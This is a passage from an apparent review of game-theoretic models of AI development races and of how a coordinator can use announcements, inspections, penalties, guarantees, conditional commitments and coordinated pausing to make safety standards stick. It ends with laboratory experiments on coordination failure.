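These results are for strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. In the middle row, the firms face a coordination game. For example, the hazard might be 9% and the leader might be on the threshold, one year of racing ahead of its rival. The leader can race from the start, which is worth 3.45 years of profit, or slow down for two years until the rival draws level. Slowing down is worth 3.70 if the leader expects the rival to pace from then on and 3.40 if it expects the rival to keep racing, so its best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do.

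An agreement can also come too late. At the same hazard, two evenly matched firms above the threshold benefit from pausing only if safety can catch up in less than about 15 months. If it takes longer, the lost growth and continuing risk make waiting worse than racing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to reach. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall from 5% to 1% and from 10% to 2%.

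The firms in this model count a disaster only as lost profit. At a hazard of 4% a year, both are content to race, although the chance of disaster over ten years is about one in three. They have no coordination problem, and an agreement that suited them would not protect anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took society's losses into account.

### Hidden capabilities

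AI companies usually have more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the capability earns nothing, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival. A firm that secretly stops pacing can use the lag to build a lead, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

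With the numbers above and a hazard of 6% a year, joint pacing holds only if the lag is shorter than about ten and a half months. At 9% the limit is about six years, and above 10% there is no limit. If the lag is too long, both firms still prefer joint pacing, but each would gain by breaking away, so secrecy has turned a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. A coordinator could reverse this by revealing internal progress, without fining anyone. Fudenberg and Koh, much like Amodei, suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to do this.

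Faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the delay is usually long, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium, because neither firm would respond to the other's stop in time. Better detection shortens the delay but also reduces what a firm loses by letting the other stop first. Its effect depends on trust, meaning each firm's belief that its rival is rational and not a type that would never stop. When trust is only moderate, better detection can destroy the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, and a further improvement can restore it. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

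Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when the teams know each other's capabilities. The winning team then sets its safety level according to the size of its lead, and it takes large risks if it is barely ahead. This conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's result because the timing differs. Their firms can respond to a rival that cuts corners, but Armstrong's teams cannot, even though they learn how close the race is. Publishing capabilities is therefore safest when companies have the time and the means to react to what they learn.

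### Models in which racing is the only equilibrium

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) argues that AI development has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that accelerates may capture the market if its rivals hold back, and one that holds back may not survive if its rivals accelerate. By Dasdan's theorem, the only equilibrium under these payoffs is for every developer to accelerate.

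The theorem is sound, but it assumes the point in dispute. Dasdan gives informal reasons to think AI companies face such payoffs but does not estimate them. Earlier versions of the paper, which first appeared in 2025, also included the persistence of the bad outcome in the theorem. The November 2026 revision treats persistence as a hypothesis and makes the claim about AI conditional on the payoffs.

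The revision also shows that racing can be the only equilibrium even if just one party is tempted to cheat. In the developers' table, suppose that A would get 7 from undercutting a strict rival but B would get 12. B then keeps its standards low whatever A does. A would prefer to match a strict B, but it knows that B's standards will be low, so it keeps its own low too. Evidence that most AI companies would honour an agreement is therefore not enough to show that the agreement would hold if it needs all of them.

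Repeated play can sustain cooperation even when both sides are tempted to cheat, and Dasdan calculates how much detection this requires. In the earlier example of repeated play, with a payoff of 12 for cheating and a 60% chance of another round, the cooperative plan holds if inspectors detect at least 27% of breaches and never raise a false alarm.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about states. In its model, each state's payoff is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability growth, so a state that does more of it always lowers its payoff, and every state cuts safety to the minimum. But the payoff formula has no term for the harm from a disaster. The paper justifies this by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. States that feared misaligned AI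 as much as defeat would have different payoffs.

Models that include the possibility of disaster can also produce a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work, has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. The paper therefore lists mergers among the policies that could sometimes help, along with devices that let firms commit themselves.

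### States and a moratorium

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the dispute to one inequality. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to arrive gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the added danger. A country that stays on the baseline path while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of arriving first.

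Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20%. If the rival is on the baseline path, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 0.3 × 60 = 18. If c is below 18, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 18, both staying on the baseline path is an equilibrium, and they are in a coordination game.

Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is. Once one country accelerates, both will bear c anyway, so the other does better to accelerate too and raise its chance of winning from 20% to 50%. This result depends on the assumption that one reckless country creates all the danger. If a second reckless country raised c by more than 18 for each country, the second would do better to hold back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that such a change would alter the game.

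In a version of the model with many rounds, countries also earn returns from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if mutual restraint brings higher returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration. Countries that expect AGI very soon have less to lose if cooperation breaks down.

A pause can also be in a state's own interest whatever its rival does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider two states that either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system. The results otherwise depend mainly on how bad losing control would be, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win, and on how much better winning is than losing safely.

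For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and moderate uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

- If losing control costs less than 0.76 times the value of a safe win, racing is the only equilibrium.
- Between 0.76 and 2.16, both racing and pausing are equilibria.
- Above 2.16, each state does best to pause whatever the other does.

If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the two limits fall to 0.23 and 1.22.

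Unequal states face a different problem. Suppose one state would have a 73% chance of winning if both behaved alike, and the harm from losing control is set at 1. The leader then pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races, because cutting corners is its best hope of overtaking. More trust would not help, since the leader already expects the laggard to race and pauses anyway. A coordinator would have to offer the laggard something or make racing less attractive to it.

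### Why the models disagree

In all of these models, a larger prize makes racing more attractive. They differ in how much of the prize a loser can still get. If a country that comes second soon gets most of the benefits of AGI, A and B are close together, and even a modest shared danger makes restraint an equilibrium.

The incentive to slow down also depends on who bears the disaster and who can prevent it. A danger that hits both parties gives both a reason to want a joint slowdown, but a party has a reason to slow down alone only if doing so reduces the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, so a high enough hazard rules out racing. In Abraham and colleagues' basic model, a country cannot reduce the danger alone while its rival accelerates, so the bad equilibrium never disappears.

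The third difference is how much the parties can see of each other's actions, and how quickly they can see it. Cheating loses most of its reward when others can see it and respond quickly, which is why Fudenberg and Koh's basic model has no prisoner's dilemma for firms that start level on the threshold. Dasdan's model has only one round, so the parties cannot respond and cheating keeps its full reward.

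Katzke and Futerman (2024) think that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence undermines itself. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. On those assumptions, a race raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the technology, so a state that wants to survive should prefer mutual restraint. They call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation. Dasdan would reply that leaders may treat falling behind as certain and a disaster as merely possible, in which case the race is no longer a stag hunt.

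None of the models measures the prize or the danger, so none can establish which game AI developers are playing. They do show that the game can differ between parties and change over time, and it may also depend on what the agreement covers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. That division is plausible because a testing standard delays a company far less than a limit on capabilities does, so the company gains less by breaking it. Announcements and inspections may then be enough for a testing standard, while a limit on capabilities needs fast detection or penalties.

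### The case for small groups

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) argues against the idea that a coordinator is most useful when it brings everyone under one standard. The paper models a population of AI researchers divided into groups, such as laboratories. Each researcher either gives something up to follow a proposed norm or ignores it. If too few members of a group follow the norm, everyone in that group risks losing part of what they have. Researchers tend to copy those who do better.

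Suppose a group succeeds only if half its members follow the norm, and each member loses half its resources on average if the group fails. A member gains by following the norm only when its own choice decides whether the group succeeds. If a tenth of the population follows the norm, a member's choice is decisive 90% of the time in a group of two, so following is worthwhile if it takes less than 45% of the member's resources. In a group of 20, a member's choice is decisive about once in 31,000 cases, so following is worthwhile only if it takes almost none of the member's resources. Cooperation can therefore start in small groups and spread as others see them succeed, but it may never start in a large group.

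LaCroix and Mohseni concluded that policy should target individual laboratories or professional bodies, make joining voluntary, and ask for a few modest commitments at a time. They doubted that a planned UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, meant for 193 member states, would do much better than the 84 sets of AI principles that already existed. They suggested that UNESCO set a common framework and leave each state to fill in the details. A coordinator would still have a role under this approach, but a smaller one than writing and enforcing a single rule.

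The result depends on the harm staying inside the group that fails. This fits a laboratory whose careless work ruins its own results or reputation, but not a disaster that would end every company's profits, because a careful group would suffer too. Every developer able to cause such a disaster has to cooperate, however many there are.

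## Theory of what a coordinator changes

In the coordination game, the two developers lack only confidence in each other, so a coordinator might only need to talk to them. Talking is not enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer gets a payoff of 12 by undercutting a strict rival.

### Announcing a standard

Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* describes a group of strangers who sit in a circle wearing name tags. Each writes down one name. If all the names match, everyone gets $100 and the person named gets $200. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, somebody walks in, puts a crown on one player's head and leaves. The crown changes none of the payoffs, but everyone now has a good reason to write that player's name, because each expects the others to write it. The crowned player is a focal point in Schelling's sense, but one that someone created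 on purpose.

The crown stops working if each player instead gets $100 every time anyone writes his name. The only equilibrium is then for all players to write their own names. An announcement can only select among equilibria that already exist.

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, applies the idea to a stag hunt much like the developers' table. He imagines two islands whose inhabitants face the same payoffs. On one island people expect friendliness and get 50 each, and on the other they expect aggression and get 20. Anyone on the second island who acts friendly gets 0. Only someone the islanders accept as a leader can change what they all expect. The leader must propose an equilibrium, because people would otherwise gain by departing from the plan.

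A focal arbitrator is a person whose announcement determines which equilibrium people play, even though they have no power to enforce it. Myerson's arbitrator needs recognised jurisdiction, because the advice loses its influence if a disappointed party can take the question to someone else. AI developers could face this problem if a government agency and an industry body announced different standards. A small difference in a body's standing can determine whether developers follow it. If A and B each think there is a 60% chance that the other will follow a body's announcement, both ignore it, because 60% is below the adoption threshold of 62.5%. If they each put the chance at 65%, both follow it.

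### Recommendations that nobody gains by disobeying

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, sets out a general theory of such recommendations. A chance device picks a combination of choices, with probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player only that player's own part. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. If p(i, j) is the probability that the device recommends i to A and j to B, and u is A's payoff, then for every recommendation i and every alternative k,

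Σⱼ p(i, j) [u(i, j) − u(k, j)] ≥ 0,

and the same must hold for B. In the developers' table, a developer that hears "high" obeys if the chance that its rival heard "high" too is at least 5/8. A public recommendation of "both high" passes easily here but fails in the prisoner's dilemma.

The theory adds more when the developers want a common strict standard but disagree about which one. Suppose developer A prefers one testing protocol and developer B another. Each gets 2 if both use its favourite, 1 if both use the other's, and 0 if they use different ones. A coordinator can toss a coin and announce the winning protocol. Each developer then does best to obey, and each can expect 1.5. If they choose independently, each can expect only 2/3 in the equilibrium where neither has an advantage.

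Private recommendations can sometimes do better still. In Aumann's example, two cautious players get 6 each and two bold players get 0 each. If only one is bold, the bold player gets 7 and the cautious one gets 2. The device picks "both cautious", "only A bold" or "only B bold" with equal probability, and tells each player only their own move. A player told "cautious" expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying. A player told "bold" knows the other was told "cautious", so obeying yields 7 rather than 6. Both therefore obey and average 5, compared with 4⅔ in the equilibrium where each randomises independently. The recommendations must be private because a player who knew that both had been told "cautious" would switch to bold. The developers in the table don't need this secrecy, because a public recommendation already gives both of them their highest payoff.

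### Promises between rivals

Instead of relying on a coordinator, developers could promise each other to adopt the high standard. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such cheap talk, statements that bind no one and don't change the payoffs, may be worthless even in a coordination game. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) sets out Aumann's example. Two players get 9 each if both go for the better outcome and 7 each if both play safe. If only one goes for the better outcome, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who has decided to play safe therefore wants the other to take the risk, since this raises the safe player's payoff from 7 to 8. That player will promise to go for the better outcome, just as an honest player would, so the promise gives no information.

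Aumann's argument applies to the developers' payoff table. A developer that plans to keep the low standard gets 7 if its rival adopts the high standard and 5 if the rival doesn't, so it gains 2 by persuading the rival to adopt. If honest and dishonest developers make the same promise, B's promise gives A no reason to raise its estimate of the chance that B will adopt from 50% to the 62.5% A needs to adopt too. But the argument holds only when a developer that keeps the low standard gets more if its rival adopts the high one. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a hare is worth 3 whatever the others do, so a hare hunter has nothing to gain by lying. Aumann's argument also helped to persuade Harsanyi to stop giving priority to the better equilibrium.

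Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted the logic but doubted the conclusion. If B believes A's promise, B adopts, and A then does best to keep its word, which earns it 10 rather than 7. They call such a promise self-committing. A developer has no reason to lie if it expects its rival to believe it. Charness points out that both views are consistent and that the outcome depends on what the players believe about each other's credibility.

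The timing of a message may matter too. Farrell suggested in 1988 that Aumann's criticism is compelling if a player chooses an action first and then a message, but much less clear if the message comes first. A company that promises careful testing when its product is almost finished has probably already decided whether to do it, while one that promises it before planning the product can still base that decision on its rival's response. In the prisoner's dilemma neither order helps, because a player still gains by breaking a promise that the rival believes.

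A neutral coordinator does not have the rival's motive for lying, since it never receives the payoff of 7. But a coordinator that always wants the high standard will recommend it whether or not it expects the companies to comply. Its recommendation can create a focal point, but A learns nothing about B in particular from it. To inform A about B, the coordinator has to find out what B is doing and be willing to report when B is not complying.

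### Verification and the inspectors' incentives

Inspection does not have to be very accurate to help in the coordination game. Suppose A thinks B is as likely to adopt as not, and an inspector reports on B before A chooses. The inspector passes every developer that has adopted the high standard, but also passes some that haven't. If it wrongly passes 60% of the latter, a pass raises A's estimate to

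0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625,

which is exactly the adoption threshold. An inspector that misses more than half of all laggards is therefore good enough. The requirement is tougher if A starts out more suspicious. With an initial estimate of 30%, the inspector can miss only about 26% of laggards. With six developers that all need one another, each starting with even odds on every rival, it can miss about 10%.

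This assumes that inspectors do their best. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market, in which a government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire a private regulator to show that they meet the targets. Private regulators choose whether to pay for good inspection methods, and AI companies see this choice before deciding how safe to be.

Paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour discourages them from investing in good methods. Suppose good methods cost a regulator 1 per company, and poor methods cost nothing but never catch anyone. If companies behave safely whenever they see that a regulator uses good methods, that regulator catches no one, earns no bounty and loses 1. Regulators therefore stop investing in good methods, and companies stop behaving safely. Bova and colleagues recommend always paying regulators except when they miss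 unsafe behaviour that they should have found. With a payment of 3, a good regulator then earns 2 after costs, and a poor one earns nothing when the government discovers what it missed. The government must be able to discover these failures itself, so it still needs its own expertise when private regulators do the inspecting.

### Penalties, subsidies and guarantees

A coordinator with money or legal power can change the payoffs themselves. Suppose it charges a penalty t to any developer that keeps the low standard, whatever the rival does. In the coordination game, the 7 becomes 7 − t and the 5 becomes 5 − t. The adoption threshold falls to

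(5 − t) / ((3 + t) + (5 − t)) = (5 − t) / 8.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where the 12 becomes 12 − t, the same calculation gives (5 − t)/3 when t is at least 2. When t is less than 2, a developer does better with the low standard even if it is certain its rival will adopt the high one.

| Penalty for staying low | Threshold in the coordination game | Threshold in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
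| 0 | 0.63 | No confidence is enough |
| 1 | 0.50 | No confidence is enough |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 3.5 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the coordination game, a penalty of 1 makes the two standards equally good bets, and a penalty above 5 makes the high standard strictly better whatever the rival does. In global-games theory, where each developer has slightly inaccurate information about the payoffs, a penalty just above 1 is enough to make both adopt the high standard. That is about a fifth of the penalty needed to move a developer that is sure its rival will stay low. In the prisoner's dilemma, the penalty must exceed 2 before mutual adoption is a strict equilibrium, and at 3 each developer still needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will adopt. Penalties and announcements therefore work together over much of the range.

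These figures assume that the coordinator catches every offender. If it catches only half, the penalty must be twice as large to have the same effect. Larger groups also need larger penalties. When six developers must all adopt and each decides independently, a penalty of 1 still leaves a developer needing to be 87% confident that each rival will adopt, down from 91% without a penalty. In the version of the theory where the six have private doubts about the payoffs, a borderline developer puts the chance that all the others will adopt at 1/6, so the penalty must exceed about 3.7 to make it adopt.

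A coordinator can instead protect a developer that adopts the standard alone. If it guarantees this stranded adopter a payoff of g instead of 0, the threshold in the coordination game becomes (5 − g)/(8 − g), so a guarantee of 2 lowers the threshold to one half. The coordinator needs no power over companies that refuse, and if the guarantee works, it costs nothing because nobody is stranded. A subsidy of 1 to every adopter lowers the threshold as much as a penalty of 1 does, but the coordinator pays 2 in total if the subsidy succeeds.

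In the prisoner's dilemma, a guarantee of 2 has no effect, because a developer still gets 12 by undercutting a strict rival and 5 by matching a lax one. A guarantee above 5 would create a new problem, because each developer would be willing to adopt the standard alone but would prefer that the other do so.

Myerson shows that later dealings can sometimes take the place of a fine. His players face a prisoner's dilemma and then a coordination game, and they plan to play the good equilibrium of the second game only if nobody cheated in the first. Suppose the two developers first agree to slow down, where one that cheats gets 12, and a year later choose a testing standard, with the same payoffs as in the coordination game. A developer that cheats gains 2 now and loses 5 later, so it does better by keeping the agreement if it values next year's payoffs at more than 40% of this year's. The threat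 to play "both low" after cheating is credible because "both low" is an equilibrium of the second game. But the honest developer would also lose 5, so both would be tempted to forgive the cheating and play the good equilibrium anyway.

### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment removes the risk of adopting alone. It also helps with a problem in Farrell and Saloner's model of standards, in which two firms may each be willing to follow but too unsure of the other to adopt first. Both firms can sign at once and learn from the result that the other was willing.

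If A expects B to refuse, A still has no reason to sign, because it gets 5 either way. The coordinator can fix this by promising each signer a small bonus if the agreement fails. With a bonus of 0.1, A gets 5.1 by signing when B refuses and 10 by signing when B signs, so signing is better in both cases. Economists call this kind of conditional agreement an assurance contract, and the version with the bonus a dominant assurance contract. If the developers respond as predicted, both sign and the coordinator never pays the bonus.

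With more than two developers, the coordinator also has to choose how many signatures bring the agreement into force. Treaties set this number in a minimum-participation clause. Suppose each of six developers would lose 5 by adopting the standard, but each adoption would benefit every developer, including the adopter, by 2. No developer would adopt alone, because it would lose 3 overall, but each would gain 7 if all six adopted.

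| Signatures required | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 35 |
| 6 | 7 | None remain outside | 42 |

In each row, signatories stay because the agreement would collapse if one left. In the first two rows, outsiders stay out because they would lose more than they gain by joining. Requiring six signatories produces the best result but lets a single company block the agreement. A lower requirement is easier to meet, but each company would prefer to be one of the outsiders. If any one lax company can cause a disaster that ruins all of them, a lower requirement does not solve the problem.

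*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to be safe to the race model in which unsafe developers work faster but risk a setback. Before the race, two developers can each offer to be safe, and the commitment holds only if both agree. If a developer then breaks the commitment, its rival or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. A developer that never signed faces no punishment.

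The earlier payoffs for a speed advantage of 50% explain why this can work. At a setback risk of 0.5, an unsafe developer gets 1.5 against a safe rival but only 0.75 against an unsafe one. If committed developers are safe only with partners that also commit, a developer who refuses to sign gets 0.75, while one who signs and keeps the promise gets 1. At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers get 1.2 each, so both refuse to sign and nobody punishes them. A blanket penalty on unsafe work could have stopped them even though both were better off working unsafely.

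In simulations, Han and colleagues find that voluntary commitments reduce unsafe development when developers would collectively benefit from being safe, without discouraging risk-taking when they would collectively benefit from it. The commitments depend on sanctions for developers who break them. When punishing a violator slows the punisher as much as the violator, some developers sign and then break their commitments.

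This is evidence against the view that only a rule for everyone can work. But the model again counts only the developers' own payoffs, so if two developers both refuse to sign, their choice might be good only for them.

### Deciding for the parties

Negotiation can fail even when everybody wants an agreement, because each side waits for the other to give way. Myerson works through a dispute over $20 in which each minute of arguing costs each side $1. In the equilibrium where neither has a better claim, each has about a 5% chance of giving up every minute. The dispute lasts almost ten minutes on average, and its cost cancels out the expected gain. An arbitrator who tosses a coin at the start gives each side an expected $10. Two companies that each insist on their own testing protocol could similarly waste most of the benefit of a common one.

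*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways of settling on a common standard. In a committee, the parties negotiate before either makes an irrevocable choice. In a market, they don't negotiate, and they coordinate successfully if one commits first and the other follows. The committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and in the paper's model it does better overall, even allowing for the value of speed.

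A system that lets parties negotiate and also act on their own does even better than a committee alone. The more coordination matters compared with the disagreement over which standard to use, the more this mixed system resembles a pure committee. For AI safety, this suggests letting companies adopt their preferred strict standards while negotiations continue. But in this model both parties want to use the same standard, as with a technical standard. A company that would rather undercut a strict rival could use a slow committee to gain time.

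### Four versions of coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for AI developers, in four versions, that combines several of a coordinator's functions. Developers or auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too. All of them resume only after someone has investigated the danger and adequate safeguards are in place.

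| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells the others | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Developers publish results | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through a contract | The developers together |
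| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing relies mostly on announcements, with some reputational pressure. The pausing agreement adds binding commitments and changes the payoffs through contractual penalties. The mutual auditor mainly adds verification and also decides when developers may resume. In the last version, the law imposes the commitment on companies, and a regulator can fine them.

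Moving down the table makes companies more confident that their rivals will comply before it removes their own temptation to breach the agreement. A failed test can add to that temptation, because a company whose rivals have all stopped may have more to gain from continuing than it had before. Alaga and Schuett note that a developer could breach the agreement and pay the fine. The fine therefore has to exceed what the developer would gain by continuing while its rivals have stopped, and that gain could be very large for a company about to release a profitable model.

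Companies might also cause unnecessary pauses under the scheme, either to hold back rivals if they are ahead or to catch up if they are behind. Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept, and think the law should eventually require pausing. When they wrote, there was no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits.

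### A common limit on speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference a binding rule could make. In the model, three laboratories develop AI during a takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all three. Delay reduces the danger because it gives safety knowledge time to accumulate.

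A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the danger enough to justify the cost. For a common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, the only cost is a month's later profits, or r = 0.25%. For a laboratory that chooses alone, the required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's future value. The first term is 0.75%, three times the figure for the common rule, because each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The second term is 7.5%, because a laboratory that slows down alone also reduces its odds of winning the prize. The total is about 8.3%, 33 times the figure for the common rule.

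| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows to the common-rule level | 0.06% for that one, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| All race, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 5.8% |

The takeoff period lasts 18 months when laboratories race and 69 months under the common rule. The rule is close to a complete pause in capability research. If one laboratory adopts the same limit alone, its rivals slow down somewhat, but the industry gets only 27% of the risk reduction it would get under the common rule.

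The first row is an assumption. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capabilities. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is instead 25%, the common rule still reduces it, to 3.8%, but there is much less to gain.

The benefit of delay also depends on how fast safety knowledge grows. In the main case, a year of safety research removes about 64% of the danger at every later stage. Without this learning, even a common rule would not slow development, because delay would only prolong exposure to existing systems. The model excludes any danger after the takeoff period ends.

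More safety work does not remove the incentive to race. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing would still carry a 54% chance of catastrophe, compared with 4.1% under a common rule. When safety research becomes more productive, laboratories speed up, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the gain. Gan therefore expects the race to continue just as fast under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for audits but sets no speed limit.

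The case for a binding rule partly reflects how Gan set up the game. Each laboratory chooses one research share for the whole period and cannot respond if a rival speeds up. If all followed the common rule, each would gain by going faster, so an unenforced pledge fails. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms see each other's progress and respond at once, slow development can sustain itself. Han and colleagues' voluntary commitments also differ from the one-company restraint in the table, because they lapse when a rival refuses and penalize a rival that cheats. Gan's result shows that unconditional restraint by one company is weak, but not that every voluntary arrangement is.

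### When a rule covers only part of the industry

A rule can make products less safe if it applies to the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety, the developer first, and they share the revenue from the final product. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both.

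A simple case of their model shows how the rule backfires. Suppose the product's revenue is twice its safety level and the companies split it equally, so each receives revenue equal to the safety level. Each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, because adding more would cost it more than the extra revenue it would receive. The product's safety is 1, and each company earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

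Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.8. The product already exceeds that level, but the requirement lets the developer invest nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work. The specialist on its own would add only 0.5, but the requirement forces it to add 0.8. The developer earns 0.8 instead of 0.75, the specialist's profit falls to 0.16, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.8.

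In this example, any minimum between 0.75 and 1 has the same effect. A minimum below 0.75 changes nothing, and one somewhat above 1 raises safety because it exceeds the level the companies had reached without it. The harm therefore comes from a rule that is both weak and misplaced. Laufer and colleagues find the effect in a wide range of cases where, without the minimum, the developer would have invested in safety and the specialist would have made a profit.

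Regulating both companies can work much better. If the regulator requires a safety level of 1 from the developer and 2 from the finished product, each company adds 1. Safety doubles compared with no regulation, and each company earns 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0.75. Neither would invest this much alone, because half of the extra revenue would go to the other. The regulation lets each company rely on the other's investment, and both would have reason to support it.

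## Experiments in which players have no coordinator

Economists test theories of coordination by having people play games for money. The experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows which game the players are in. Some experiments add a manager, an arbiter or a mediator. Experiments without one provide the baseline, because players have to find the better equilibrium on their own.

### When the lowest effort sets everyone's reward

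Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put 14 to 16 people in a group. Each person chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player's payoff in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20m − 0.10e,

where e is the player's own effort and m is the lowest effort in the group. If all choose 7, each earns $1.30. If all choose 1, each earns $0.70. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

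Any effort level is an equilibrium if all players choose it. A player who goes higher alone pays 10 cents per step without raising the minimum, and one who goes lower reduces the minimum and also loses 10 cents per step. A safety standard that fails if a single developer ignores it has the same structure.

A player who goes up a step gains 10 cents if all the others are at least that high, and loses 10 cents otherwise. The adoption threshold for each step is therefore 1/2, lower than the 5/8 in the developers' table. But in a group of 15, the other 14 must all take the step, so if they decide independently, each must be at least 95% likely to take it.

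The groups played ten rounds, and after each round they were told the lowest effort anyone had chosen. Effort fell quickly to the worst of the seven equilibria and stayed there. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of such experiments, reports that players soon settled on the best outcome when the experimenters temporarily removed the penalty for exceeding the minimum. Effort collapsed again, despite this success, once the penalty returned and made high effort risky.

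Pairs did much better, as long as the same two people played each other repeatedly. They reached the best outcome, while people who got a new partner each round did not.

Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, notes that first-round choices were roughly similar across versions of the experiment, so the failure of large groups can't be explained by their starting out much more pessimistic. In Crawford's account, players' first choices vary because they are unsure of one another, and they then adjust to what they see. The lowest of 15 varied choices is usually much lower than the lower of two. If each player has a 10% chance of starting at 1, a group of 15 has a 79% chance of having at least one such player, compared with 19% for a pair. This explanation doesn't require players to reason at length about what others believe.

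In a 1991 experiment, van Huyck and colleagues made the reward depend on the median effort of nine players instead of the lowest. Groups stayed close to their first-round results and reached neither the best equilibrium nor the most cautious one. A standard that works once most developers follow it may likewise depend on its starting point. Devetag and Ortmann warn that this version also penalized players much more steeply for straying from the group, so comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of using the median.

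Six companies agreed on the White House's dates for auditors, which is more than a pair but far fewer than 15. Di Girolamo (2015) compared groups of three and six over ten rounds of the lowest-effort game and found that the groups of three coordinated better. Other experimenters have reproduced the collapse with as few as six players.

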